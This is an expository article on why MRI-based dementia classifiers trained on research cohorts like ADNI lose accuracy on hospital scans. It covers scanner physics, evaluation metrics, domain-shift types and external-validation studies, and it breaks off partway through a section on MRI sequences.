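# Moving neuroimaging classifiers from research MRI to hospital scanners and CT

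## Research scans, hospital scans, CT and the classifiers trained on them

A neuroimaging classifier is a computer program that takes a brain scan and returns the probability that the person has a particular disease. Much of the work concerns dementia, especially Alzheimer's disease, which accounts for 60 to 70% of dementia cases (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection*). In Alzheimer's, the hippocampus and amygdala, two small structures deep in the temporal lobe, shrink and the fluid-filled ventricles widen, often before anyone notices a decline in memory. A scan that shows anatomy well can therefore show signs of the disease.

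Most of these classifiers were trained on research scans, which studies acquire from selected volunteers under a fixed protocol with quality checks. Hospital scans are acquired during routine care, so their scanners, settings and quality vary. *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023) found considerably lower performance on scans from Paris hospitals than on research data. Many patients have only a CT scan, and a network trained on MRI cannot simply be used on CT.

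### What MRI and CT record

An MRI scanner's magnet aligns hydrogen nuclei in the body, most of them in water and fat. A radio pulse knocks them out of alignment, and the scanner detects the signal they give off. The nuclei then realign at a rate that differs between tissues, and T1 is the time constant of this recovery. A T1-weighted MRI is timed so that differences in T1 appear as differences in brightness. White matter, the brain's wiring, is bright, grey matter is darker, and the fluid around and inside the brain is nearly black. This contrast makes anatomy easy to see, which is why most dementia classifiers use T1-weighted images. Other timings produce other types of image, such as T2-weighted MRI, in which fluid is bright.

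In CT, an X-ray tube and detectors circle the head and record how much of the beam gets through from each angle. A computer then reconstructs how strongly each point inside the head absorbs X-rays. These values are on a calibrated scale, measured in Hounsfield units, with water at 0 and air at -1000. MRI brightness has no such scale, so the same number can stand for grey matter on one machine and white matter on another. However, CT shows only weak contrast between the two tissues.

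MRI and CT both produce a three-dimensional grid of voxels, small boxes that each hold one brightness value. The T1-weighted research scans in *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) have 256 × 256 × 166 voxels, or nearly eleven million. Each voxel measures 0.9 × 0.9 mm within a slice, and each slice is 1.2 mm thick. Hospital scans often have slices several millimetres thick. Each voxel averages the tissue inside it, so in a thick slice the edge of the hippocampus, which is about a centimetre across, blurs into its surroundings.

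Field strength is the strength of an MRI scanner's magnet, measured in tesla (T). Most clinical scanners are 1.5T or 3T, and a 3T scanner gives about twice the signal-to-noise ratio of a 1.5T scanner. Before some MRI scans, staff inject a contrast agent, a gadolinium compound that brightens blood vessels and some lesions. Radiologists ask for it when they suspect a tumour or inflammation, so whether a scan uses contrast depends partly on the patient's suspected illness.

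### A research cohort and a hospital archive

Many dementia classifiers were trained on data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a multi-centre study that began in 2004. *Overview of ADNI MRI* (Jack, Arani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the study standardises its images so that differences between scans reflect biology and not method. A central laboratory at the Mayo Clinic writes a version of the protocol for each scanner model and sends it out electronically, so sites do not have to enter the settings by hand. The laboratory certifies every scanner at the start and again after major upgrades. Software then compares dozens of imaging parameters in each incoming series with the protocol, and trained analysts check the images for movement and other faults. Of the 17,525 T1-weighted series from ADNI's first three phases, 98% passed.

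Even so, ADNI is less uniform than its reputation suggests. The first phase, up to 2009, used 1.5T scanners; newly enrolled volunteers were then scanned at 3T, and the third phase, from 2016, ran entirely at 3T. In the first phase, each examination ended with a scan of a phantom, an object of known geometry that reveals distortions. ADNI recommends versions of those early scans corrected for warping, uneven brightness and scanner drift, so two laboratories that download ADNI data may start from differently processed images. Voxel size also varies. *Evaluation of Cross-Protocol Stability of a Fully Automated Brain Multi-Atlas Parcellation Tool* lists 1.2 × 0.94 × 0.94 mm for 1.5T scanners from Philips and GE, but 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.25 mm for those from Siemens, which is about three quarters more volume. Jack and colleagues advise users to adjust for the differences that remain after standardisation.

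ADNI chooses its volunteers just as deliberately. Until its fourth phase began in 2023, it excluded people with cerebrovascular disease. Infarcts of the cortex (the scars of strokes at the brain's surface) ruled a volunteer out, as they would in a typical Alzheimer's drug trial. Elderly hospital patients often have both Alzheimer's and vascular damage.

The image archive of the 39 public hospitals of Greater Paris holds hospital scans going back decades. Bottani, Burgos and colleagues (2021) examined its contents in *Automatic quality control of brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images*. Staff fill in many of the descriptive labels by hand, so to find the T1-weighted scans, a neuroradiologist had to pick out 3,736 different label values that might refer to one. The team dropped images with fewer than 40 slices and drew 5,500 of the rest at random. These came from 4,177 patients and scanners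 from four manufacturers, and about 59% were acquired at 3T. Two trained raters graded each image from three central slices.

The raters in Paris rejected 26% of the images outright, either because the head was cropped or because software had already divided the image into tissue types. They graded another 30% as bad quality, 28% as medium and only 16% as good. These figures aren't directly comparable with ADNI's 98%, because ADNI's analysts were judging scans made for the study and the Paris raters used stricter grades, but the gap is still large. Contrast agent was also common, appearing in 41% of the good images and 76% of the bad ones. The file labels were an unreliable guide to its use, since 987 of the 1,629 images that the raters judged free of contrast agent had labels suggesting an injection.

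### From scan to probability

To grade the rest of the archive automatically, Bottani and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network, the type of network behind many dementia classifiers. Its steps are typical:

1. Software prepares the scan. It evens out slow drifts in brightness, lines the head up with a standard template, rescales the brightness values and crops away the background. What remains is a block of 169 × 208 × 179 voxels, each 1 mm on a side.
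2. Small three-dimensional filters slide through the block. At every position a filter multiplies the voxels beneath it by a set of weights and adds up the products, so that one filter may give a high value at an edge and another at a patch of even brightness.
3. A pooling step keeps only the strongest value in each small neighbourhood, which coarsens the grid. After five rounds of filtering and pooling only a few cells remain along each side, and each of them summarises a large part of the head.
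4. Three final layers combine these values into one score per class. With a score *s*₁ for "disease" and *s*₀ for "no disease", the probability of disease is *p* = e^(*s*₁) / (e^(*s*₀) + e^(*s*₁)).

The weights start out random. During training, the network processes scans with known labels, a loss function penalises low probability on the correct label, and an optimiser changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The same training produces a dementia classifier if the labels are diagnoses instead of quality ratings. It doesn't restrict the network to using the hippocampus, or even anatomy. The Paris network detected contrast agent as well as the human raters when trained to do so.

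Many classifiers work on single two-dimensional slices rather than the whole head. *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) contrasts this practice with a network that takes in the full volume plus maps of grey matter, white matter and fluid. If a study divides slices at random between training and test sets, slices of one person's brain end up in both, and the network can score well by recognising the person. Repeat scans of one patient cause the same problem, so a sound study keeps all of each person's data in the same set.

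An older and more transparent design measures the brain first. A segmentation program assigns each voxel to a structure and computes volumes, which a simple rule or a small statistical model then classifies. FreeSurfer, long the standard program, takes about 30 minutes per scan in the set-up that *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026) describes, while SynthSeg+, a neural network for the same job, takes 12 seconds. But their volumes are not interchangeable, and in that study clinical cut-offs tuned to FreeSurfer volumes systematically misclassified people when applied to SynthSeg+ volumes. *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (2025) compared SynthSeg with FastSurfer, a fast relative of FreeSurfer, over 73 repeat sessions spanning 17 years. The two differed by about half a cubic centimetre on the left hippocampus, which measured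 roughly five cubic centimetres. That difference is around three to five times the spread from session to session within either program.

### Sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom it clears. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and chance level is 50% when there are two classes. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. If half of them are ill, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has an accuracy of 80%, and three in four of the people it flags have the disease. If one in ten is ill, its accuracy drops to 72%, and only one in four of the people it flags has the disease. Its balanced accuracy stays at 80%. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity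 with the share of flagged people who are ill, falls from 0.82 to 0.39. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) lists accuracy and F1 among the measures used most in comparative studies of medical imaging, so many published figures are poor guides to how a classifier will perform in a clinic with a different mix of patients.

*LoV3D* (2026) presents a system that sorts scans into normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment (a measurable decline short of dementia) and dementia. On AIBL, an Australian cohort, it reached 82.9% accuracy but 74.2% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on each of the three classes. Chance would give a balanced accuracy of 33%.

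All these measures require a cut-off, a probability above which the classifier calls a scan diseased. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random patient a higher score than a random control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC can mislead because it ignores the cut-off. If a new scanner raises everybody's score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but the old cut-off now flags many healthy people as diseased.

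External validation means testing a finished model on data from a source that was not used to build it. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, for instance, trains on ADNI and tests on a separate cohort, OASIS-3. This is stricter than holding back some ADNI participants, but OASIS-3 is also a research collection, as are AIBL and MIRIAD, on which *LoV3D* reports 95.4% of scans correct. MIRIAD's 523 scains come from 69 people and a single 1.5T scanner in London. A good result on MIRIAD is evidence about performance on a second research scanner, but little evidence about performance on a hospital archive like the one in Paris.

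### The formal types of domain shift

Domain shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If X is a scan and Y is its label, their joint probability P(X, Y) equals both P(X) × P(Y | X) and P(Y) × P(X | Y). Hoffmann (2025), in *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis*, distinguishes three basic types of shift by which of these factors changes.

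In **covariate shift**, the distribution of scans, P(X), changes while the rule linking scan to label, P(Y | X), stays fixed. Hoffmann's example is a program that outlines brain structures and is given T2-weighted scans instead of T1-weighted ones. The images look different, but the correct outlines are the same. A network can still fail in this case because it learns the rule only for images like those it was trained on, and nothing guarantees its behaviour on others.

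**Prior shift**, also called label or prevalence shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays fixed. It occurs, for example, when a classifier trained on equal numbers of patients and controls is used in a clinic where one person in ten has dementia. If the new prevalence is known, Bayes' rule corrects the network's output odds by multiplying them by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. An output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds have fallen from 1 to 1/9, so the corrected odds are 4/9 and the probability is about 0.31. This works only if the network's probabilities were accurate at the original prevalence.

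**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), which means the correct answer for the same scan changes. Hoffmann imagines a model that has learned to infer old age from large ventricles and is then applied to children with Canavan disease, an inherited disorder that often enlarges the ventricles too. Differences in how diagnoses are assigned can also cause concept shift. ADNI sorts its participants into diagnostic groups as part of the study, whereas *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* had to identify its hospital patients from the diagnostic codes in their records. The same scan may therefore get different labels under the two systems.

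Doctors care about the anatomy behind a scan, so *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a variable Z to these definitions. Z is the person's true anatomy, and the scan X is an imperfect measurement of it. Where a disease affects the anatomy and the anatomy affects the scan, the joint probability is P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z), and each factor can change separately. P(Y) is how common the disease is. P(Z | Y) is how the disease appears in the brain, which may differ if one group of patients is older or at a later stage. P(X | Z) is how a given brain appears in the scan. A change in P(X | Z) is called acquisition shift, and it can come from the scanner, protocol, resolution or image processing. Population shift, in the broad sense, covers changes in who is scanned, how common the disease is and how doctors diagnose it. Castro and colleagues use the term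 more narrowly, for differences in anatomy between populations, and have separate names for changes in prevalence and labelling.

The added variable also shows why scanner differences are not always covariate shift, although they are usually classified that way. Covariate shift assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same across scanners, but it can change. If a second scanner renders the border of the hippocampus so that it looks smaller, an image that indicated early disease on the first scanner may indicate a healthy brain on the second, and more data from the first scanner would not reveal this.

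Moving a classifier from a cohort to a hospital usually brings both kinds of shift. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on high-resolution 3T research scans of mostly older patients and then used with ordinary 1.5T scanners on people of other ages. The images differ in quality, and the brains differ in size and disease. ADNI's procedures contribute to both kinds of shift, since discarding poor images narrows P(X | Z) and excluding people with strokes changes the anatomy in the dataset. Huang and colleagues review 83 studies of methods for handling domain shift in Alzheimer's detection and distinguish robustness to equipment from robustness to patients. They find that most of the studies test only the first, or at best transfer between institutions.

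## How much accuracy is lost outside research data

About three quarters of the studies covered in *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection* reached accuracy above 90% in separating people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people. A few passed 99%, though most of those used small single-site datasets and had no external validation. On harder tasks, such as telling mild cognitive impairment from normal cognition, accuracy was typically 70–85%.

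Hospitals see few cognitively normal volunteers. People come to a memory clinic, the outpatient service that assesses suspected dementia, because they, their families or their doctors have noticed something wrong. Some have Alzheimer's disease, others have mild cognitive impairment or another dementia, and some worry about their memory but do not meet the criteria for cognitive impairment or dementia. Moving a classifier from a research cohort to such a clinic means using it on both new scanners and a comparison group that is harder to tell apart from patients with the disease.

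### Two tests in Dutch memory clinics

In *Pre-trained MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification models to classify memory clinic patients* (2020), de Vos, Schouten and colleagues trained a classifier on 76 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 173 cognitively normal people from a community study. All were scanned on one Siemens 3T scanner in Graz, Austria. Software derived 130 measurements from each T1-weighted scan: grey matter density in 48 regions, the volumes of 14 deep structures and cortical thickness in 68 regions. A logistic regression combined these into a score between 0 and 1. The AUC was 0.94 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

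The team then applied the classifier to 189 patients from four Dutch memory clinics, each with its own 3T scanner. Of these patients, 61 had Alzheimer's disease, 61 had mild cognitive impairment and 67 had memory complaints only. The AUC was 0.85 for separating Alzheimer's from memory complaints and 0.70 for separating it from mild cognitive impairment.

The effect on individual patients was larger than one would expect from the AUC. In Graz, a cut-off of 0.5 gave 88% sensitivity and 89% specificity, so about 78% of the people who scored above it had Alzheimer's disease. In the Dutch clinics, the same cut-off flagged 74% of the patients with Alzheimer's (about 45 people), 51% of those with mild cognitive impairment (about 31) and 19% of those with complaints only (about 13), so only about half of the flagged patients had Alzheimer's.

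The loss also depended on which brain measurement the classifier used. Separate classifiers for grey matter density and cortical thickness did about equally well in Graz, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.92. In separating patients with Alzheimer's from those with complaints in the Dutch clinics, their AUCs fell to 0.86 for density and 0.76 for thickness, on the same patients and scanners. Nothing in the Graz data showed which measurement would transfer better, and the combined model gave thickness the largest weight.

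Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis*, found a much smaller loss. They trained a convolutional network and a support vector machine, an older method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups, on 336 patients and 520 controls from ADNI. They then tested both on 199 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 138 people with memory complaints from a biobank of eight Dutch university medical centres. The network transferred no better than the support vector machine. Using maps of grey matter, its AUC fell from 0.933 to 0.876, while the support vector machine's fell from 0.940 to 0.896.

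Bron and colleagues attribute the small drop to the similarity between the two collections. Both were multi-centre studies with standardised cognitive testing, the same diagnostic criteria for Alzheimer's and high-resolution T1-weighted scans. The controls were more alike than usual, since 106 of the 520 ADNI controls also had memory complaints. It may also have helped that ADNI's scans come from many scanners, whereas the Graz classifier was trained on scans from one. The result therefore applies more to a well-organised academic memory clinic than to an ordinary hospital archive.

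Using the same classifiers, Bron and colleagues found it harder to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. The support vector machine's AUC fell from 0.756 in ADNI to 0.665 in the Dutch data, and the network's fell from 0.742 to 0.702. Only 48 of the Dutch patients developed dementia, so these estimates have wide margins of error.

### Changing the scanner while the task stays the same

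Patients and scanners both changed in the Dutch tests. Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, reduced the influence of the patients by choosing a task that does not depend on the diagnosis. Their network, AVRA, predicts the grade from 0 to 4 that a radiologist would give for shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe, the region that contains the hippocampus. A single neuroradiologist graded all 3,117 scans, so disagreement between raters cannot explain the results. The team trained every version on 1,568 people, and when they added scans from another cohort, they removed ADNI scans with the same grades to keep the mix of grades constant.

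A network trained only on ADNI scans agreed with the radiologist at a weighted kappa of 0.70 on other ADNI scans and 0.61 on hospital scans from 12 European sites. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts a disagreement of two grades twice as heavily as a disagreement of one. Two radiologists typically reach between 0.6 and 0.8.

That average covers very different sites. The table gives the kappa for two of the European clinics, C1 and C2, which each used a single 3T scanner, and for two research cohorts. AddNeuroMed is a European study whose protocol was designed to match ADNI's. No version was trained on scans from either clinic.

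| Test scans | Trained on ADNI only | ADNI plus a Stockholm memory clinic | ADNI, Stockholm and other European clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI (held-out people) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| AddNeuroMed | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Clinic C1 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Clinic C2 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The scans from C1 had visibly different brightness from ADNI's, and the network trained only on ADNI graded them systematically too low. At C2 it did almost as well as on ADNI. Testing it at either clinic alone would have given a misleading picture of how it performs elsewhere. More varied training data recovered much of the loss at C1 without reducing performance on ADNI, but agreement on AddNeuroMed fell.

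Unfamiliar diseases reduced agreement less than the unfamiliar scanner at C1 did. Agreement was 0.63 for patients with dementia with Lewy bodies and 0.69 for those with Parkinson's disease dementia, although neither disease was in the ADNI-only network's training data. It was 0.51 for Alzheimer's patients from the same European sites. Mårtensson and colleagues suggest that the Alzheimer's patients had more severe shrinkage, where the network's tendency to grade too low mattered most. They also warn that a classifier trained to tell Alzheimer's from normal ageing would probably label Lewy body dementia as Alzheimer's, because the patterns of shrinkage look alike.

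The group also scanned 12 people twice on each of three Siemens scanners in a single day. Each person's grades barely changed, except on the one 3T scanner, which gave noticeably different results for some people. The participants were younger adults, nine of them with multiple sclerosis, so the test covers little of the range of shrinkage seen in dementia. But the result fits the pattern at C1 and C2, where most of the accuracy loss was at one site and the loss at the other was close to zero.

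Song, Yi and colleagues (2022) went in the opposite direction in *On the reliability of deep learning-based classification for Alzheimer's disease*, training a network at one hospital and testing it on outside cohorts. The training data came from 2,765 cognitively normal people and 1,192 patients with Alzheimer's dementia at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, all scanned with the same protocol on Philips 3T scanners. The network takes three horizontal slices that include the hippocampus. AUC fell from 0.987 in cross-validation to 0.940 on ADNI, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.6%. Both datasets compared patients with cognitively normal people, so the comparison group changed much less than in the Dutch tests, though country, age and severity could still differ.

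The design of the network had a large effect on this loss. A standard version reached an AUC of 0.827 on ADNI. Processing the three slices separately and combining the results later raised this to 0.886. Adding instance normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network image by image and so removes some of the differences in contrast, raised it to 0.927. Two changes to the training procedure accounted for the rest of the gain. These gains held for GE, Philips and Siemens scanners. In cross-validation at Samsung, separate processing improved the AUC by only 0.009, compared with 0.059 on ADNI, and the later changes made little difference. A developer using only Samsung's data would therefore have had almost no reason to prefer the version that transferred well.

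To imitate the thick-slice scans that hospitals often acquire, Song and colleagues then kept at most 25 horizontal slices from each scan, about 5 mm apart. Without retraining, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.940 on Samsung's own patients and 0.875 on ADNI. These figures are probably too favourable, because real thick slices blur small structures, whereas slices picked from a high-resolution scan remain sharp. The team acknowledges that the thick-slice scans were simulated.

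The last test used ten people who had been scanned on both the Philips 3T machine at Samsung and a GE 1.5T machine at another centre, Chaum. The final version of the network gave each person more similar scores on the two machines than the standard version did. But the scans were 300 days apart on average, long enough for Alzheimer's disease to progress, and ten people are too few to estimate how often a diagnosis would change.

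### Research networks in a London NHS trust

Martin, Biondo and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroimaging‐based artificial intelligence for predicting dementia progression*, tested networks on a broader population of 1,140 people from the South London and Maudsley NHS trust, of whom 58.4% were white, 19.7% Black and 11.0% Asian. According to *Brain-age is associated with progression to dementia in memory clinic patients*, clinicians had referred these people for imaging as part of routine care. The networks were three-dimensional convolutional networks trained to separate Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition, using data from ADNI, from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), a large US research collection, or from both.

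In London, the networks classified between 65.3% and 68.6% of people correctly. That is more than 20 percentage points below what most studies report on research data, but the task was also much harder. The London patients with dementia were scanned at least three months before their diagnosis, so many were at an earlier stage than the patients in the training data. The comparison group were clinic patients with no record of dementia, who were not necessarily healthy. Some may have developed dementia later or been diagnosed elsewhere, in which case a correct prediction of dementia would have been counted as an error.

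Martin and colleagues also tested whether a network's output, its probability of Alzheimer's dementia, was related to how soon a person received a diagnosis. They used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor multiplies the rate at which an event occurs. After adjustment for age, sex and a cognitive test score, the hazard ratio was 3.58 for the network trained on NACC, 4.67 for the one trained on ADNI and 4.35 for the one trained on both. A ratio of 4.67 means that a person with an output of 1 would receive a diagnosis at 4.67 times the rate of someone of the same age, sex and test score with an output of 0. A 0.1 rise in output multiplies the rate by 4.67^0.1, or about 1.17.

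The scan therefore still provided information that the cognitive test did not, even in a clinic whose data differed greatly from the training data. Martin and colleagues conclude that the networks predict progression effectively. This is fair for ranking a group of patients by risk, but an accuracy below 70% is too low for diagnosing an individual. Training on both research collections gave no clear advantage over ADNI alone, since the confidence intervals of all three hazard ratios overlap.

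Adding cognitive tests can also make a model less dependent on the scanner. *Robust and interpretable AI-guided marker for early dementia prediction* describes a model that combines structural MRI with cognitive tests, and its predictions generalized from research data to memory clinics in the UK and Singapore. Cognitive scores don't depend on the scanner or imaging protocol, though they vary with education and language.

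Classifiers tend to lose less accuracy when moved between research cohorts, but this can be because the test is easier. On MIRIAD, *LoV3D* classified all 346 dementia scans correctly without adaptation, and its 24 errors were all scans of healthy people that it labelled as mild cognitive impairment. MIRIAD includes no one with mild cognitive impairment, so the test could not measure how well *LoV3D* distinguishes people with that condition, which is the distinction memory clinics find hardest.

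Hospital tests can also understate the loss, because they leave out scans that software cannot process. In *Predicting future dementia from routine clinical MRI and linked healthcare data*, which uses NHS records and scans, 495 people with dementia had a T1-weighted scan, but only 259 of those scans passed the team's checks. Song and colleagues also excluded 150 people because the software failed to align their thinned-out scans with a standard template. In daily use, a classifier would have to return an answer for these patients, or doctors would have to do without one.

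### Dividing a loss between scanner and patients

Part of the loss that de Vos and colleagues measured comes from the choice of comparison group. The AUC for identifying patients with Alzheimer's was 0.85 against people with memory complaints and 0.70 against people with mild cognitive impairment. Both comparisons used the same Alzheimer's patients, clinics and scanners, so the comparison group accounts for almost all of the 0.15 difference.

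The earlier drop, from 0.94 in Graz to 0.85 in the Dutch clinics, cannot be divided in this way because the scanners and the participants both changed. People with complaints replaced volunteers from the community, and the patients with Alzheimer's were less ill in the clinics. Their average score on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point cognitive test on which lower is worse, was 24.0, compared with 20.4 in Graz.

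De Vos and colleagues corrected statistically for differences among the four Dutch scanners, but deliberately not for differences between Graz and the Netherlands. Everybody from Graz was either healthy or had probable Alzheimer's, while the Dutch data contained a different mix of diagnoses. If the Dutch brains had thinner cortex on average, the correction could not have separated the effect of the scanner from that of the disease, and it might have removed signs of disease.

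Even within a single cohort, accuracy can depend heavily on the comparison group. *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction* reports average risk scores from an MRI-based network for the Chinese cohort SILCODE: 0.21 for normal controls, 0.36 for people with memory complaints, 0.55 for people with mild cognitive impairment and 0.72 for patients with Alzheimer's. It also reports the mean and spread of the scores on a linear scale. If each group's linear scores are normally distributed, the AUC for Alzheimer's is about 0.91 against normal controls, 0.82 against memory complaints and 0.68 against mild cognitive impairment. De Vos and colleagues' figures of 0.94, 0.85 and 0.70 fall by almost the same amounts. A change of comparison group could therefore account for most of their loss, although the scanners may also have contributed.

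Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, review a system that identifies Parkinson's disease from movement recorded by smartwatches, not from brain scans. Its balanced accuracy was 91.2% in distinguishing Parkinson's patients from healthy controls and 72.4% in distinguishing them from people with other conditions that doctors might confuse with Parkinson's. Both figures come from cross-validation on one dataset, so the 19-point gap reflects the harder comparison.

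Disease severity can also differ between research cohorts. According to *AdaptAD* (2026), the Alzheimer's patients in OASIS-3 had a mean MMSE of 24.9, against 21.3 in ADNI. Of the 189 patients in OASIS-3, 126 had a global Clinical Dementia Rating of only 0.5, the lowest grade above normal. Many of them resembled people ADNI labels as having mild cognitive impairment. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and how often the disease occurs, shifted in the same direction for all of the several methods tested on OASIS-3, including a logistic regression on brain volumes. Because the methods were so different, the common shift suggests a cause in the data, and the milder patients are a likely reason.

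Diagnoses in clinics are also less certain. The Dutch group in de Vos and colleagues' study included possible as well as probable Alzheimer's disease, while the London and Paris studies took their labels from health records. If a classifier is right about the true disease 90% of the time, and 10% of the clinic's diagnoses are wrong for reasons unrelated to the scan, the classifier's measured accuracy will be only 82%. This is how often the classifier and the clinic are both right or both wrong (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Diagnostic errors can also inflate measured accuracy. If doctors consulted the same scan before making the diagnosis, they and the classifier can make the same mistake, which is then counted as a correct classification.

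Even a perfect experiment probably could not divide the total loss into a scanner loss and a patient loss that add up, because the scanner's effect depends on the patients. A blurred hippocampus matters little when the disease is advanced and much more when the case is borderline, so a scanner that causes few errors among research volunteers may cause many among memory-clinic patients. Song and colleagues' results give rough support for this, using slice thickness and dataset as the two changes. Thick slices alone lowered AUC by 0.046 at Samsung, and moving to ADNI with the original slices lowered it by 0.047. Both together lowered it by 0.112, which is more than the sum of 0.093.

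A better design changes the scanner or the comparison group one at a time. Studies can measure the effect of the scanner by scanning the same people on research and hospital machines within a short period, and the effect of the comparison group by keeping the scanner the same and replacing healthy controls with clinic patients. Few studies have done either with more than a handful of people. Until they do, a drop in accuracy on hospital data is poor evidence of how much accuracy a better method for handling scanner differences could recover.

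### Prevalence and predictive value

Prior shift can make a classifier less useful with no new scanner and no difference in how the disease looks. Doctors and patients mostly want to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. If the prevalence is *π*, the sensitivity *Se* and the specificity *Sp*, then

PPV = *Se* × *π* / (*Se* × *π* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *π*)).

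If half of 1,000 people have a disease, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 450 of the 500 who are ill and 50 of the 500 who are not. Of the 500 people it flags, 450 are ill, so its positive predictive value is 90%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are ill, it flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 others, and its positive predictive value falls to 50%. The AUC and balanced accuracy would be the same in both cases.

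The calculation is quicker with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by *Se* / (1 − *Sp*), which is 9 here. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1.

Lower sensitivity and specificity also reduce a classifier's positive predictive value. De Vos and colleagues' classifier had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 81% for distinguishing Alzheimer's from memory complaints, so a positive result multiplies the odds of Alzheimer's by only 3.9. Its positive predictive value would be about 80% if half the people tested had Alzheimer's and 30% if one in ten did.

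Research datasets are often much closer to an even split between people with and without the disease than the places where a classifier might be used. In MIRIAD, 46 of the 69 participants have Alzheimer's disease. Correcting for this requires the local prevalence, which differs between a specialist memory clinic and a general practice. Low prevalence makes negative results more reliable. In the example with 90% sensitivity and specificity, when one person in ten is ill, 810 of the 820 people whom the classifier clears (nearly 99%) are free of the disease, compared with 90% when half are ill. The same classifier could therefore be of little use for confirming dementia in general practice but still help to rule it out.

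## How scanners and protocols change the image

Acquisition shift changes the scans themselves, whereas prevalence affects what a positive result means. The same brain gives different voxel values on two machines, even if the scans are only an hour apart. Some causes are physical, and others are choices made by manufacturers, hospitals and radiographers.

### Brightness without a unit

An MRI sequence is a timed series of radio pulses and magnetic field changes that produces an image. The spoiled gradient echo is one of the simplest T1-weighted sequences. In this sequence, a radio pulse tips the tissue's magnetisation by a flip angle *a*, the scanner records a signal, and the cycle repeats after a repetition time TR, measured from one pulse to the next.

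Let *M* be the magnetisation along the magnet's field just before a pulse, as a fraction of its full value. The pulse turns *M* sin *a* sideways, where the receive coils can detect it, and leaves *M* cos *a* along the field. The scanner then destroys, or "spoils", what remains of the sideways part. By the next pulse, the missing magnetisation, 1 − *M* cos *a*, has shrunk by the factor *E* = e^(−TR/T1). After many pulses the cycle settles into a steady state, so *M* = 1 − (1 − *M* cos *a*) × *E*. Solving for *M* and multiplying by sin *a* gives the signal:

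*S* ∝ sin *a* × (1 − *E*) / (1 − *E* cos *a*)

Tissue with a short T1 recovers more between pulses, so it looks brighter.

T1 is longer in stronger magnets. *Fast whole brain relaxometry with Magnetic Resonance Spin TomogrAphy in Time-domain (MR-STAT)* reports a mean T1 at 3T of 1086 ms in grey matter and 658 ms in white matter. *In vivo T1 and T2 relaxation time maps* (O'Reilly and Webb, 2021) reports 327 ms in grey matter and 275 ms in white matter at 0.05T. T1 grows roughly as a power of field strength, and fitting a power curve to each tissue's two measurements gives about 886 ms for grey matter and 568 ms for white matter at 1.5T. The table applies the signal equation to these T1 values with a TR of 20 ms. Contrast is the difference between the white and grey matter signals divided by their sum.

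| Field strength and flip angle | Grey matter signal | White matter signal | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5T, 20° | 0.094 | 0.127 | 0.15 |
| 3T, 20° | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.18 |
| 3T, 10° | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.10 |

Halving the flip angle changes the contrast more than doubling the field strength does. The smaller angle makes grey matter about 19% brighter but hardly changes white matter, so multiplying the whole image by one number cannot undo the difference.

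These figures show only the direction and rough size of the effects. Published T1 values differ widely between methods. *Towards a barrier-free anthropomorphic brain phantom for quantitative magnetic resonance imaging* lists a range of 700 to 1700 ms for white matter and 1000 to 1800 ms for grey matter. Grey matter also contains more water than white matter, which lowers the real contrast.

The equation gives the signal only up to a constant factor. That factor depends on the magnet, the coils, the amplifier and the scaling that the scanner's software applies before storing the image, so a stored value of 400 has no meaning by itself. Researchers therefore rescale each image, often by its own minimum and maximum. This removes a common factor, but the images can still differ in contrast between tissues. Rescaling can also add a difference when a scan uses gadolinium, which shortens T1 and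 brightens blood vessels. If a few bright vessels raise the maximum, the rest of the brain becomes darker after rescaling.

### Sequences, coils and software versions

Most high-resolution T1-weighted scans use a more elaborate sequence, which Siemens calls MPRAGE, GE calls BRAVO and Philips calls TFE. An extra pulse first inverts the magnetisation. The scanner then waits for a set interval, the inversion time, before reading out the image with a rapid train of small-angle pulses.

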